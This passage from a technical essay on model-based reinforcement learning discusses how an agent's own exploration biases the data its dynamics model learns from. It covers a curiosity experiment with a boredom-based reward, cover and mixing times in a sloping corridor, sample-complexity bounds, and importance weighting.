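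Denrell proved in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* that the bias remains even if learners sample an apparently bad option less often instead of avoiding it completely. Suppose an agent makes one more jump after a bad first one, and nine more after a good first one. The average estimate is then $-0.5$ in the first case and $+0.1$ in the second, because nine extra jumps dilute a lucky start far more than one extra jump dilutes an unlucky one. Denrell also found that most learners who update their beliefs by Bayes' rule underestimate the option.

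According to Denrell and March, slower or less precise learning weakens the effect because the learner keeps trying an option after a bad start. But if jumps really did lead left on average, a slow learner would waste more of them before it stopped.

### When the asymmetry fails

The asymmetry depends on two assumptions, which Vanlooy, Harris and colleagues (2026) set out in *The road not taken*: the learner finds out about an option only by choosing it, and it chooses according to what it expects. If an agent also receives data from another source, or if resets and random actions take it to places it would not have chosen, it can get evidence against its pessimistic errors too.

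Even when both assumptions hold, people do not always show the bias. Vanlooy and colleagues had volunteers draw balls from two bags with identical contents, after a first phase in which one bag came up 12 times and the other 4, which was meant to make the more frequent bag seem better. They found no lasting bias when the draws could win points, but when the draws could only cause or avoid a loss, the bias persisted in both people's choices and their estimates.

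Missing information may also explain only part of what looks like a hot stove effect. In *Patterns of choice adaptation in dynamic risky environments*, people who saw only the outcomes of their own choices picked the better option 44% of the time when an option was improving and 67% when one was getting worse. When they saw the outcomes of both options, the gap shrank from 23 percentage points to 12.

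Optimistic errors can also survive, because the agent tests an overrated action only if the model ranks it first. Suppose an action is worth 2, the model predicts 4, and the agent's usual action gives 5. The agent never tries the overrated action, so the error stays. Kumar and Becker's inequality does not rule this out, because it limits only the model's prediction for the best rule. In an environment with irreversible states, the agent can also test an action too late to use what it learns.

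Optimism in the model is most dangerous when the agent stops learning before it acts. Ross and Bagnell analyse a method that collects one batch of data, fits a model to it and derives a policy. Where the data are thin, the model may predict much better results than the agent would actually get, so the policy sends the agent there. Because the model is never retrained, the agent keeps returning to regions where the model is wrong. An agent that keeps learning would collect the missing data on these visits. Ross and Bagnell's remedy relies on this by repeatedly adding data from the current policy to data from a separate exploration distribution.

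## How close does a self-taught model come to one trained on evenly gathered data?

In Yu and colleagues' square world, a dynamics model trained on a curious agent's data had about one and a half times the error of a model trained on the oracle dataset. A model trained on a random agent's data had 26 times the oracle model's error. The oracle dataset was also about 940 times as large as any agent's data and included places that no agent could reach, so these ratios don't measure the effect of even coverage alone.

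### The experiment

The environment is a two-dimensional version of mountain car, a problem in which a car is too weak to drive straight up a hill. The attractor works like a valley and the repellers like hills, and their forces alter the acceleration the agent chooses. The environment has no goal, gives no reward and never resets the agent. The same action in the same state always has the same result.

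Each agent acts for 30,000 steps. At every step it stores the new transition and trains its dynamics model on a sample of everything stored so far. Then it stops acting and trains the model for another 30,000 steps on the stored transitions. During this phase, the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, drops to a tenth of its value whenever the error has not fallen for 3,000 steps. Yu and colleagues ran each kind of agent 128 times, always in the same landscape and from the same starting point.

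Yu and colleagues tested every model on transitions held back from the oracle dataset. The error is the root-mean-square distance between predicted and true next states, as a percentage of the largest distance between any two points in the test set. That largest distance spans the whole state space, so even a 1% error could be a large part of the distance covered in one step. They do not report the error of a model that always predicts no change, so the percentages are more useful for comparing agents than for judging any one model.

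### A reward that wears off

The environment gives no reward, so the main agent in the study computes its own, called an intrinsic reward, which Yu and colleagues base on boredom. Alongside the dynamics model, the agent trains a meta-model that predicts the next state from the current state, without the action as an input. At best, the meta-model learns the average result of the agent's usual behaviour in each state.

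Write $P(s'\mid s,a)$ for the dynamics model's prediction and $Q(s'\mid s)$ for the meta-model's. The gap between them is

$$L(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s'\mid s,a)\,\log_2\frac{P(s'\mid s,a)}{Q(s'\mid s)}.$$

This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two predictions agree. It grows as the meta-model gives less probability to the states that the dynamics model predicts. Training the meta-model shrinks the gap, and the agent's reward is the amount by which it shrinks:

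$$R(s,a) = L_{\text{before}}(s,a) - L_{\text{after}}(s,a).$$

A simplified example shows how the reward fades. The agent can move left or right, and the dynamics model already predicts both results with certainty. The meta-model starts by giving the two results equal odds, and each update moves its prediction halfway towards the result of the action just taken.

| Action | Meta-model's probability for the result | Gap in bits | Reward |
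|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.50 → 0.75 | 1.00 → 0.42 | 0.58 |
| Right again | 0.75 → 0.875 | 0.42 → 0.19 | 0.22 |
| Left | 0.125 → 0.5625 | 3.00 → 0.83 | 2.17 |

The reward for an action falls each time the agent repeats it and rises while the agent neglects it. The agent also learns a value function, an estimate of the total reward that will follow from each state, so it can head for rewards several steps away.

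Yu and colleagues considered using the gap $L$ itself as the reward. They argue that the agent would then fixate on a few outcomes and its policy would narrow towards a single action in each state, but they did not run such an agent to check.

Neither $L$ nor $R$ involves the real next state, because both compare the predictions of two models. A high reward is therefore no evidence that the dynamics model is wrong. Averaged over the agent's policy $\pi$, the gap splits into two parts:

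$$\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,L(s,a) = I(S';A\mid s) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\bar P(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,Q(\cdot\mid s)\big).$$

The term $I$ is the information that the action carries about the next state, and it is large where the agent's different actions lead to different results. The other term contains $\bar P$, the average prediction under the current policy, and is large when the agent has changed its behaviour and the meta-model does not yet reflect the change. The algorithm thus favours varied and changing behaviour, and relies on this to produce good data for the dynamics model.

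### Taking the algorithm apart

Yu and colleagues compared the boredom agent with four simpler agents, each with fewer working parts than the one before.

- The learning-progress agent has no meta-model. Its reward is the drop in the dynamics model's own prediction error after an update, a common form of artificial curiosity.
- The replayed-reward agent also lacks a value function. At each step it receives a reward drawn at random from those that boredom agents had earned at the same point in their runs. The rewards have a realistic size for that stage of the run, but they do not depend on what the agent has just done.
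- The noise-reward agent receives random numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.01, which matches the overall spread of the boredom agents' rewards.
- The random agent learns no policy.

The table gives the average error for each source of data, with the standard deviation across runs in brackets.

| Source of training data | After collection | After further training |
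|---|---|---|
| Oracle dataset | 0.84% (0.01) | 0.84% (0.01) |
| Boredom agent | 1.72% (0.14) | 1.24% (0.05) |
| Learning-progress agent | 1.76% (0.15) | 1.29% (0.09) |
| Replayed-reward agent | 1.76% (0.14) | 1.30% (0.09) |
| Noise-reward agent | 2.06% (0.30) | 1.63% (0.21) |
| Random agent | 22.3% (10.0) | 22.1% (10.1) |

All five agents collected the same number of transitions and trained the same kind of network, so the difference between 1.2% and 22% must come from which transitions they collected. This is the study's best-supported result. Further training reduced the four rewarded agents' errors by 21% to 28%, but the random agent's by less than 1%. Some of the random agent's runs also went much better than others, as its large standard deviation shows.

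Yu and colleagues used the Mann–Whitney test, which compares the ranks of the runs, to check whether the boredom agent's advantage over the two closest alternatives could be due to chance. At the end of collection, the p-value was 0.003 against learning progress and 0.0006 against replayed rewards. After further training, the values were 0.00006 and 0.00000006. The test statistics also imply that a randomly chosen boredom run has a lower final error than a randomly chosen learning-progress run about 64% of the time. Against replayed rewards, the figure is 69%.

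The advantage is real in this landscape but small, at about 0.05 percentage points. The boredom agent was also more consistent, with about half the spread of the other two.

### Coverage and error do not match exactly

The boredom, learning-progress and replayed-reward agents visited new cells of the square at nearly the same rate, faster than the other two. They also kept a higher coverage entropy, because they avoided the attractor and approached the repellers more often.

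The noise-reward agent visited an intermediate number of cells but spent much of its time in a few of them, apparently because it got stuck against the walls or in corners. Its coverage also varied widely from run to run. Yet its final error was only 1.63%, which suggests that a model can be accurate despite very uneven training data, as long as the agent has seen a wide range of situations at least a few times.

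Coverage of the square cannot easily explain the boredom agent's small lead either, since the three curious agents covered it equally well. The lead may come from the speeds and accelerations they tried, which the coverage scores don't measure.

### How much did the kind of curiosity matter?

Replacing random actions with a policy trained on pure noise closed 96% of the gap between the random agent and the oracle model, and boredom closed 98%. Escaping the attractor seems to have mattered far more than which kind of curiosity drove the agent out, although Yu and colleagues do not draw this conclusion.

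The result with replayed rewards supports the same conclusion. These rewards contained no information about the agent's own actions, and the agent had no value function to plan with, but its error was only 0.01 percentage points higher than that of the learning-progress agent. In Yu and colleagues' results, agents that could not plan did almost as well as those that could, although they wrote that an accurate model "necessitates planning visits to the vicinity of repellers".

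How could meaningless rewards help an agent explore? In its basic form, a policy-gradient method changes the policy's parameters $\varphi$ after each action by

$$\Delta\varphi = \lambda\,R\,\nabla_\varphi \log \pi(a\mid s),$$

where $\lambda$ is the learning rate. A positive reward makes the action more likely in future and a negative one makes it less likely. If $R$ is noise with mean zero, the expected change is zero, but the actual changes add up to a random drift. After a while the policy may favour accelerations towards the upper right, for example, and unlike independent random actions it will keep doing so for many steps. A steady push can carry the point away from the attractor, though it can also drive the point into a corner and hold it there. This would account for both the low error and the poor coverage entropy, but Yu and colleagues did not analyse the noise-reward agent's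 movements closely enough to confirm it.

*Exploration by Random Reward Perturbation* (Ma, Fu and colleagues, 2025) supports the general idea. The researchers added zero-mean random noise to the rewards of ordinary tasks and gradually reduced it during training. They proved that, after one update, noise in the training targets increases the spread of a network's outputs without changing their average. On a robot pushing task that gave a reward only for success, a standard algorithm scored 0 without the noise and 76 with it, compared with 78 for the best method that rewards novelty. In mountain car, the standard algorithm learned to apply no force because force carried a penalty, but with the noise it found the goal.

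Ma and colleagues also found that noise usually needed more steps than methods that reward novelty directly, and they expect noise to struggle on very long tasks. They measured task scores and did not train dynamics models, so their results are more relevant to exploration than to model error.

The choice of reward looks more important if we subtract the error that no agent could have avoided. The oracle model's error stayed at 0.84% between the middle and the end of its training, in a world without randomness and with millions of examples, so this is probably close to the limit of that network and training method. The noise-reward agent's error was 0.79 percentage points above that level, and the boredom agent's was 0.40 points above it. By this measure, once the agent could escape the attractor, a better reward halved the remaining avoidable error.

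### An unequal comparison

The oracle dataset comes from a grid with 49 values for each of the two position coordinates and 11 values for each of the two velocities and two accelerations. The number of transitions is

$$49^2 \times 11^4 = 35{,}153{,}041.$$

Yu and colleagues trained the oracle model on about 28.1 million evenly gathered examples, 80% of the total, while each agent had 30,000. The gap between the oracle and the agents therefore reflects both the oracle's even coverage and its much larger training set.

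The oracle model and the agents' models probably received a similar amount of training. Yu and colleagues trained the oracle model for 60,000 "epochs", which most likely means 60,000 updates on small batches, the same number as for the agents' models. If so, the oracle model would have needed batches of about 470 transitions to see all its training data once. The agents' models were trained repeatedly on the same 30,000 records.

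The test also favoured the oracle model, because the test points came from the same grid as that model's training points. A point inside the grid has 12 direct neighbours, and on average nine or ten of them would be in the training set, so the oracle model only had to fill small gaps between known examples. The agents' models had to predict transitions from a distribution that none of the agents had produced.

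Some of those transitions started from the unreachable places, which Yu and colleagues locate near the repellers in an earlier version of the study. They do not report how much of the grid this affects, or the error there. Even a small share could matter. Suppose that 5% of the grid is unreachable, and that the boredom agent's model is exactly as good as the oracle model everywhere else. To produce the overall error of 1.24%, the error $e$ in the unreachable part would have to satisfy

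$$0.95 \times 0.84^2 + 0.05 \times e^2 = 1.24^2, \qquad\text{so}\qquad e \approx 4.2\%.$$

An error of about 4% in places that no agent can enter would thus be enough to explain the whole gap. An engineer might reasonably ignore this error unless the agent's planner simulates paths through those places.

Separate scores for reachable and unreachable states would have settled this. It would also be useful to test each model on its own agent's trajectories, as in *Understanding the limits of latent world models*. The random agent's model might look quite accurate on that test, since the test states would mostly be near the attractor.

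### What an even sample of the same size might achieve

The missing comparison is with an oracle model trained on only 30,000 evenly spread transitions. Its error is hard to guess. A state and action in this world together have six dimensions, so 30,000 evenly spread points would cover only five or six values in each ($30{,}000^{1/6} \approx 5.6$). If the transitions were instead divided evenly among the 2,401 grid positions, each position would have only 12 or 13 of the 14,641 combinations of velocity and acceleration. The error could well be above 0.84%, and the boredom agent might match or even beat this model.

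A simple calculation shows how the cost of uneven data depends on the degree of unevenness. Suppose a world has $K$ states and the model estimates one number separately for each. With $N$ transitions, of which a share $p_k$ comes from state $k$, the expected squared error in that state is proportional to $1/(Np_k)$. Averaging over all states and dividing by the result for an even sample gives

$$C = \frac{1}{K^2}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{1}{p_k}.$$

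An agent needs $C$ times as much data as an even sampler to reach the same average error. If half the states get twice as many visits as the other half, $C$ is only 1.125. If they get ten times as many, $C$ is about 3. For a random agent in the sloping corridor with 11 squares, $C$ is about 121, based on the expected number of visits to each square. Its 30,000 steps give about the same average error as 250 evenly spread steps. If the agent never visits some state, no amount of data from the other states is enough to match the even sampler.

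Moderate unevenness therefore does little harm in this calculation, but extreme unevenness does severe harm. This pattern resembles Yu and colleagues' results, where the rewarded agents ended close together and the random agent far behind. The formula is only a rough guide to their experiment, however, because a neural network does not learn each state separately and can often use similar states to predict one it has not seen.

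All 128 runs used the same landscape, with the same attractor and repellers, so the p-values don't apply to other arrangements. A gentler slope made visits to the corridor far more even, and a weaker attractor might have let the random agent learn a much better model. The curious agents differed only slightly, so their ranking could also change in another landscape or in a world where outcomes are partly random.

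### Comparisons with more similar amounts of data

*Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Lambert, Amos and colleagues, 2020) compares evenly spaced and self-collected data for cart-pole, a task where a moving cart must balance a pole. The evenly spaced data had 16,807 transitions, which corresponds to seven values for each of four state variables and one action. The self-collected data had 3,780, taken from the end of a run in which the agent had already solved the task. The evenly spaced set was therefore about 4.4 times as large, a much smaller difference than in Yu and colleagues' study.

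Lambert and colleagues trained 50 models on each dataset and tested them on the other. Models trained on the agent's data got worse at predicting the rest of the state space as training continued. Their error on the grid rose rapidly, even while their error on held-back agent data was still slowly falling. The models trained on the grid also began to show rising error on the agent's data, possibly because a coarse grid has few points in the small region where the pole is nearly upright, which is where a successful agent spends most of its time.

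*Training Controllable World Models via Action Influence Maximization* compares datasets of equal size in a four-room world small enough to test a model on every combination of state and action. The researchers kept the network and training schedule the same, so only the data differed. Random actions from evenly spread starting points worked best and came close to matching an oracle dataset, while near-expert policies needed much more data for the same result. The researchers estimate that collecting data in a better way can help as much as tripling the amount.

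They then took about 3,000 expert demonstrations and added four batches of 100 episodes, collected in different ways. Random actions from evenly spread starts again did best, but an agent that sought out informative transitions came close as the batches accumulated. This suggests that evenly spread sampling keeps an advantage when the datasets are the same size, but that a self-directed agent can close much of the gap. However, every model also trained on the demonstrations, so none learned from self-collected data alone. An earlier, similar comparison in small artificial worlds used Little and Sommer's agent that could jump to any state. The advantage of jumping depended heavily on the world.

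The effect can be small when the policies differ only moderately in breadth. *Beyond Validation Loss* also trained two critics, models that score proposed actions, one on data from a broader robot policy and the other on the same amount of data from a narrower one. The critic with the broader data ranked pairs of actions correctly 53.4% of the time on one task and 58.9% on another, compared with 52.1% and 54.7% for the critic with the narrower data. Guessing would give 50%. Critics differ from dynamics models, but both have to learn the consequences of actions from whatever the policy happened to try.

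Self-collected data can also have an advantage, because they include the states that the agent's current policy reaches. Chen and colleagues proposed two remedies for agents that had failed after training on another agent's records. One was to train on data from a purely exploring agent, and the other was to add data that the failing agent had generated itself.

Broader data may even make a model less accurate when the state space is larger. *Training Controllable World Models via Action Influence Maximization* also used a simulated robot arm that pushes a T-shaped block, a task with too many possible states to sample evenly. The researchers scored each model from 0 to 1 on how accurately it predicted images of the arm and the block. With 3,000 demonstrations alone, the score was 0.203 on test runs similar to the demonstrations. It fell to 0.186 after they added 500 episodes from an agent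 rewarded for finding prediction errors. On test runs that pushed the block away from its usual goal, the score rose from 0.147 to 0.158, which was within the margin of error. The researchers suggest that scattered exploration creates "islands" of data that the model cannot easily connect to what it has already learned. Their method, which explored outwards from the demonstrations, raised the two scores to 0.344 and 0.165 with the same number of episodes.

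## What does a short collection period leave unlearned?

An agent that acts at random in a world without traps will eventually visit every state, but this can take far longer than an experiment lasts. In the sloping corridor, where random actions lead outward with probability 0.3 and inward with 0.7, the agent needs about 20,900 steps on average to reach square 10 for the first time. In a corridor twice as long, it needs about 100 million steps on average to reach square 20. A robot that acts ten times per second would take 35 minutes to reach square 10 and 116 days to reach square 20.

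### The wait for the last square

Let $t_k$ be the expected number of steps from square $k$ to a first arrival at square $k+1$. The agent takes one step. With probability 0.7 this leads inward, and the agent then has to get back to square $k$ before it can try again:

$$t_k = 1 + 0.7\,(t_{k-1}+t_k), \qquad\text{so}\qquad t_k = \tfrac{10}{3} + \tfrac{7}{3}\,t_{k-1}.$$

At square 0 the wall stops inward steps, so $t_0 = 1/0.3 = 10/3$. Adding up the stages gives the expected wait for square $n$:

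$$T_n = t_0 + \dots + t_{n-1} = \tfrac{35}{8}\left[\left(\tfrac{7}{3}\right)^n - 1\right] - \tfrac{5}{2}n.$$

On a flat floor, with probabilities of 0.5, the same reasoning gives $t_k = 2 + t_{k-1}$ and $T_n = n(n+1)$.

| Target | Expected wait, flat floor | Expected wait, slope | Chance of arrival in 30,000 steps, slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square 5 | 30 | 286 | almost 100% |
| Square 10 | 110 | 20,900 | 76% |
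| Square 15 | 240 | 1.4 million | 2% |
| Square 20 | 420 | 100 million | 0.03% |

The chances in the last column are approximate. The agent keeps sliding back to the bottom and starting again, so the probability that it has not arrived after $N$ steps is close to $e^{-N/T_n}$. With a budget of 30,000 steps, about three runs in four reach the end of the shorter corridor, but only about one in 3,300 reaches the end of the longer one. An experimenter who tested the budget only in the shorter corridor would not see this problem.

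More than half of the 20,900 steps go into the final move from square 9 to square 10. A general formula by Palacios and Tetali, which *Airdrop Games* (2025) quotes, explains why by linking the wait to occupancy. For the corridor it reads

$$t_k = \frac{\pi_0 + \dots + \pi_k}{0.3\,\pi_k}.$$

The numerator is at most 1, so a long wait means the agent is rarely in the square from which it could move on. The lecture notes *Notes on Randomized Algorithms* (2020) describe a walk biased against the walker as "an exponentially improbable hill to climb".

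### Cover time, mixing time and the rarest state

The cover time is the expected time for a walker to visit every state at least once, usually taken from the worst starting state. An agent that starts at square 0 has visited every square in the corridor once it reaches the far end, so the figures in the table are also cover times from that start.

*Many Random Walks Are Faster Than One* (2007) gives the range of possible cover times for a walker that picks each neighbouring node of a network with equal probability. With $n$ nodes, the cover time grows like $n\log n$ if every node connects to every other, and like $n^3$ in the worst network. Doubling the number of nodes in the worst network multiplies the time by about eight, whereas doubling the length of the sloping corridor multiplies it by about 4,800 because the slope biases the steps.

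The mixing time is the time after which the agent's position no longer depends much on where it started. A short mixing time can accompany a very long cover time, because the agent can settle quickly into a long-run distribution that rarely includes some squares. In the sloping corridor, an agent that starts at square 10 drifts inward by 0.4 squares per step, so the distribution of its position is close to the long-run one within a few dozen steps. In that long-run distribution, only one visit in 8,371 is to square 10.

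Write $\pi_\star$ for the smallest occupancy of any state, here $1/8{,}371$. One visit is rarely enough to learn a state's transitions, so Chan, Ding and Li (2020), in *Learning and Testing Irreducible Markov Chains via the k-cover Time*, defined the $k$-cover time as the expected time until every state has at least $k$ visits. For reversible chains, which include the corridor, they proved that up to constant factors it equals

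$$\frac{k}{\pi_\star} + \text{cover time}.$$

Collecting 100 visits to every square of the shorter corridor therefore takes about 860,000 steps. By then square 0 has nearly half a million visits, most of them of little use. If the model has to be accurate in every state, the rarest state determines how long the agent must continue. *Empirical and Instance-Dependent Estimation of Markov Chain and Mixing Time* (2019) similarly bounds the largest error in any state by a quantity proportional to $\sqrt{d/N_{\min}}$, apart from a logarithmic factor, where $d$ is the number of states and $N_{\min}$ is the number of visits to the least visited one.

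The agent visits square 10 only three or four times in an average run of 30,000 steps, so it can learn almost nothing about the slope there. After four visits, its estimate of the probability of moving inward has a standard error of about 0.23.

### Learning from one unbroken run

Wolfer and Kontorovich (2018), in *Statistical Estimation of Ergodic Markov Chain Kernel over Discrete State Space*, worked out how long a single run must be to learn all the transition probabilities of a Markov chain. Their method counts how often each state follows each other state. It succeeds if the run has at least $c\,m_1$ steps and also at least $c\,m_2$ steps, where

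$$m_1 = \frac{\max\{d,\ -\ln(\varepsilon\delta)\}}{\pi_\star\,\varepsilon^2} \qquad\text{and}\qquad m_2 = \frac{\ln\big(d\,\lVert\mu/\pi\rVert\,/\,\delta\big)}{\pi_\star\,g}.$$

- $\varepsilon$ is the largest error allowed in any state, where a state's error is the sum of the absolute errors in its next-state probabilities.
- $\delta$ is the accepted chance of failure, and $c$ is a constant that is the same for all chains.
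- $g$ is the pseudo-spectral gap, which is roughly one divided by the mixing time.
- $\lVert\mu/\pi\rVert$ measures how untypical the starting distribution $\mu$ is of the long-run occupancy $\pi$. It equals 1 if they are the same and is never more than $1/\sqrt{\pi_\star}$.

The first part of the bound, $m_1$, is the time needed to collect enough records of the rarest state. Estimating a distribution over $d$ outcomes takes about $d/\varepsilon^2$ records, and the chain visits the rarest state once every $1/\pi_\star$ steps on average. The second part, $m_2$, is the time needed for each state's share of visits to settle near its long-run value, which takes longer if the chain mixes slowly.

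For the shorter corridor with $\varepsilon = 0.1$, $\delta = 0.05$ and a start at square 0, the first part is 9.2 million steps and the second is about 200,000, leaving out $c$. For the longer corridor, the first part is 84 billion steps. Wolfer and Kontorovich also proved a nearly matching lower bound, so no method can do much better on the hardest chains. Their hard chains contain one state that is difficult both to reach and to estimate.

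The corridor is easier than those chains, at least for an agent that knows it can only move to a neighbouring square and so has one number to learn per square. The agent would need about 340 visits to square 10 to reach the required accuracy with 95% confidence. Collecting them would take about 2.8 million steps, still more than 90 times the budget of 30,000.

The dependence on $\pi_\star$ comes from requiring accuracy in every state. Wolfer and Kontorovich note that Hao and colleagues, in a parallel study, weight each state's error by its occupancy, which allows bounds that do not involve $\pi_\star$. An agent can therefore need billions of steps to achieve a low error in every state, even when it needs few to achieve a low average error over the states it usually visits.

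The bound does not account for actions because it is for a Markov chain, which describes what happens under one fixed policy. It therefore covers an agent that acts at random throughout, but not one that changes its policy as it learns. Even for the random agent, the estimated probabilities are averages over its actions, while a dynamics model needs separate estimates for each action. With $A$ equally likely actions, each action gets $1/A$ of a state's records, so the agent needs about $A$ times as many steps. In Yu and colleagues' square world, that factor would be 121 if the model learned each acceleration separately.

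An agent also cannot easily tell whether it has run long enough. Methods exist for estimating both $\pi_\star$ and $g$ from a single run, with margins of error. The $k$-cover time describes the required length more precisely, but nobody had such a method for it when *On the $\alpha$-lazy version of Markov chains in estimation and testing problems* (Fried and Wolfer, 2021) compared the two approaches. These methods also assume that the list of states is known. If an agent does not know the corridor's length and never reaches square 10, its records are consistent with a corridor of ten squares.

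### With a simulator that can start anywhere

A simulator that can be set to any state removes the wait. To learn all the next-state probabilities to the same accuracy, it needs about $d/\varepsilon^2$ draws from each of $d$ states, or $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ in total. For the shorter corridor, this is 12,100 draws instead of 9.2 million steps, again leaving out constants. The ratio between the two is

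$$\frac{d/(\varepsilon^2\pi_\star)}{d^2/\varepsilon^2} = \frac{1}{d\,\pi_\star},$$

which is 1 if the agent visits all states equally often, 761 in the shorter corridor and about 1.9 million in the longer one.

Theorists have mostly studied an easier goal than an accurate model. Azar, Munos and Kappen (2012), in *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model*, asked how many draws an agent needs to estimate the value of every action in every state. The value is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes that action and then acts as well as possible, with rewards discounted by a factor $\gamma$ per step. With $S$ states and $A$ actions, the answer is of the order of

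$$\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^3\,\varepsilon^2}\,\log\frac{SA}{\delta}.$$

The term $1/(1-\gamma)$ is roughly the number of steps the agent looks ahead. If it grows from 10 to 20, the agent needs eight times as many draws. No term depends on how hard a state is to reach, so a corridor twice as long needs only about twice as many draws.

Each state-action pair receives $1/(SA)$ of these draws, and the number of draws per pair barely grows with the number of states. With a million states, this can be far too few to estimate a million next-state probabilities. The model is then wrong in most of its details, but the values are still accurate because the agent only needs the average value of the next state. Pollsters can likewise estimate a country's average income from a thousand people.

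Azar and colleagues' guarantee holds for one reward function. If the reward changes, the same draws may no longer be enough, especially if someone chooses the new reward after seeing the model's errors.

Zurek and Chen (2026), in *Bellman Residual Bracketing*, showed that the simplest method, which builds a model from counts and plans with it, finds a nearly optimal policy with no more than the number of draws given above, for any useful accuracy. They also proved that no method that fixes the number of draws from each pair in advance can improve on this by more than a constant factor. Azar and colleagues published an earlier lower bound in 2013 that was meant to cover methods that choose their draws as they go, but Zurek and Chen report gaps in its proof.

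### Acting from a start state

An agent without such a simulator has to travel to the states it wants to learn about. *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2020) studies an agent that explores in episodes of $H$ steps without seeing any reward. The same stored data must then be enough, on its own, for the agent to find a nearly optimal policy for every reward function it might be given.

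For each state and each step of the episode, their agent first learns a policy that reaches that state at that step as often as possible. It then collects data with a mixture of these policies, so it doesn't rely on chance to reach rare states. It needs about $H^5S^2A/\varepsilon^2$ episodes when $\varepsilon$ is small. This number grows polynomially with the number of states, whereas a random walk can take exponentially long. The long waits in the corridor table are therefore due to random behaviour, provided that some policy can get up the slope more reliably.

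If no policy can, the agent gives up on the state. Jin and colleagues set a threshold of $\varepsilon/(2SH^2)$ and ignore a state at a given step if even the best policy reaches it with a lower probability. With 11 states, episodes of 20 steps and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the threshold is about 1 in 88,000. Ignoring such states costs little. There are at most $SH$ combinations of state and step, and the agent can miss at most $H$ in reward after each, so the total loss is at most

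$$SH \times \frac{\varepsilon}{2SH^2} \times H = \frac{\varepsilon}{2}.$$

The resulting model accurately predicts the total reward of any policy that begins at the start state, but it can be completely wrong about the ignored states. Testing it on an oracle dataset would still reveal large errors.

Later methods need fewer episodes. *Adaptive Reward-Free Exploration* (2020) dropped the separate policy for each state and directly reduced the error in the predicted value of every policy under every reward. According to *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration* (Ridel and Cohen, 2026), this lowered the power of $H$ from five to four, and a further method lowered it to three. The paper also proves that no method can lower it further when the dynamics may differ between steps of an episode.

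The factor $S^2$ arises because the agent has to prepare for every possible reward function. If it only has to prepare for $M$ of them, *Optimal Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a requirement of about $SAH^3\log M/\varepsilon^2$ episodes. For a thousand states and a hundred reward functions, this is roughly 200 times fewer episodes.

| Way of collecting data | Amount needed | What the agent learns |
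|---|---|---|
| One run under a fixed policy | $\dfrac{d}{\varepsilon^2\pi_\star} + \dfrac{1}{g\,\pi_\star}$ steps | Next-state probabilities in every state, averaged over the policy's actions |
| Simulator set to any state | $\dfrac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2}$ draws | Values of all actions in all states, for one reward |
| Acting from a start state, $M$ rewards | $\dfrac{SAH^3\log M}{\varepsilon^2}$ episodes | A nearly optimal policy for each of the $M$ rewards |
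| Acting from a start state, any reward | $\dfrac{S^2AH^3}{\varepsilon^2}$ episodes | A nearly optimal policy for any reward |

The amounts in the table are not directly comparable, because they count different things (steps, draws or episodes) and $\varepsilon$ measures an error in probabilities in the first row but a loss of reward in the others. The table also omits constants and most logarithms. Still, learning every next-state probability for every action from a simulator also takes an amount of data that scales with $S^2A$. Jin and colleagues' lower bound explains the match, because in their hardest worlds an agent can be ready for any reward only if it has, in effect, learned the transition probabilities.

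All these results treat each state separately. A neural network that generalises well from similar states may need much less data, but the guarantees don't apply to it.

### Too little data or too little training

The methods behind these bounds estimate probabilities by counting, so they use each record fully as soon as it arrives. A neural network learns from a record gradually, over many updates. When a short collection period ends, the network may still have a large error, either because the agent never collected the right data or because training has not yet made full use of the data it did collect.

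States that the agent discovers late are especially likely to lack training. Suppose the agent stores one record per step and after each step trains on $b$ records drawn uniformly from the buffer. Over $T$ steps, the expected number of times it trains on a record from step $t$ is about

$$\sum_{\tau=t}^{T}\frac{b}{\tau} \approx b\,\ln\frac{T}{t}.$$

After 30,000 steps, the agent has trained on a record from step 300 about $4.6b$ times and on one from step 27,000 only about $0.1b$ times. If it then stops acting and trains for another 30,000 updates, it uses each record about $b$ more times. This raises the total for the early record by about a fifth and for the late one more than tenfold. This difference may help explain why extra training on stored data lowered the error of Yu and colleagues' rewarded agents, which kept finding new places, but barely helped the random agent.

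Gathering new transitions and retraining therefore reveals a shortage of data only if the engineer has first trained on the stored data until the error stopped falling. The choice of error also matters. *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* (2026) tracked a world model called LeWM on three tasks over ten epochs (passes through the training data). It split the error into a part shared by all the actions compared from the same starting point and a part that concerns the differences between those actions. A planner uses those differences to choose the best action.

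| Task | Fall in total error | Fall in error about differences between actions |
|---|---|---|
| PushT | 82% | 22% |
| TwoRoom | 68% | 30% |
| Cube | 28% | 1% |

On Cube, the model was almost as wrong about the effects of different actions after ten epochs as after one. Training data with more varied actions might have helped, but the network's design or training objective could also be responsible. Distinguishing these causes would require a run with new data.

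## Can better training make up for states the agent never visited?

About a quarter of 30,000-step runs in the sloping corridor end with no record of square 10. If the agent cannot collect more data, engineers can train the model differently on the existing records, build in assumptions about how the world works, or start from a larger model trained on data from elsewhere. Different training can help with states the agent has rarely visited, but the model has to extrapolate to states the agent has never visited, and the agent's own data cannot show whether those predictions are correct.

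### Giving rare records more weight

Importance weighting multiplies each record's contribution to the training loss. If the agent's share of visits to a state and action is $d(s,a)$ and the desired share is $q(s,a)$, the weight is $q(s,a)/d(s,a)$. To give the corridor's 11 squares equal influence, a record from square $k$ gets the weight

$$w_k = \frac{1/11}{\pi_k}.$$

A record from square 0 then counts 0.16 times and one from square 10 counts 761 times.

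The drawback is that a few records now largely determine the result. Statisticians measure this with the effective sample size, which *Reconstructing and resampling* (2025) traces to Kish in 1965:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

If all the weights are equal, this is just the number of records. For the corridor, with the expected number of visits to each square, it is

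$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{30{,}000}{\frac{1}{121}\sum_k \frac{1}{\pi_k}} \approx \frac{30{,}000}{121} \approx 248.$$

The divisor, 121, is the factor from the earlier comparison with even sampling, so reweighting does not recover the precision lost because of uneven visits.

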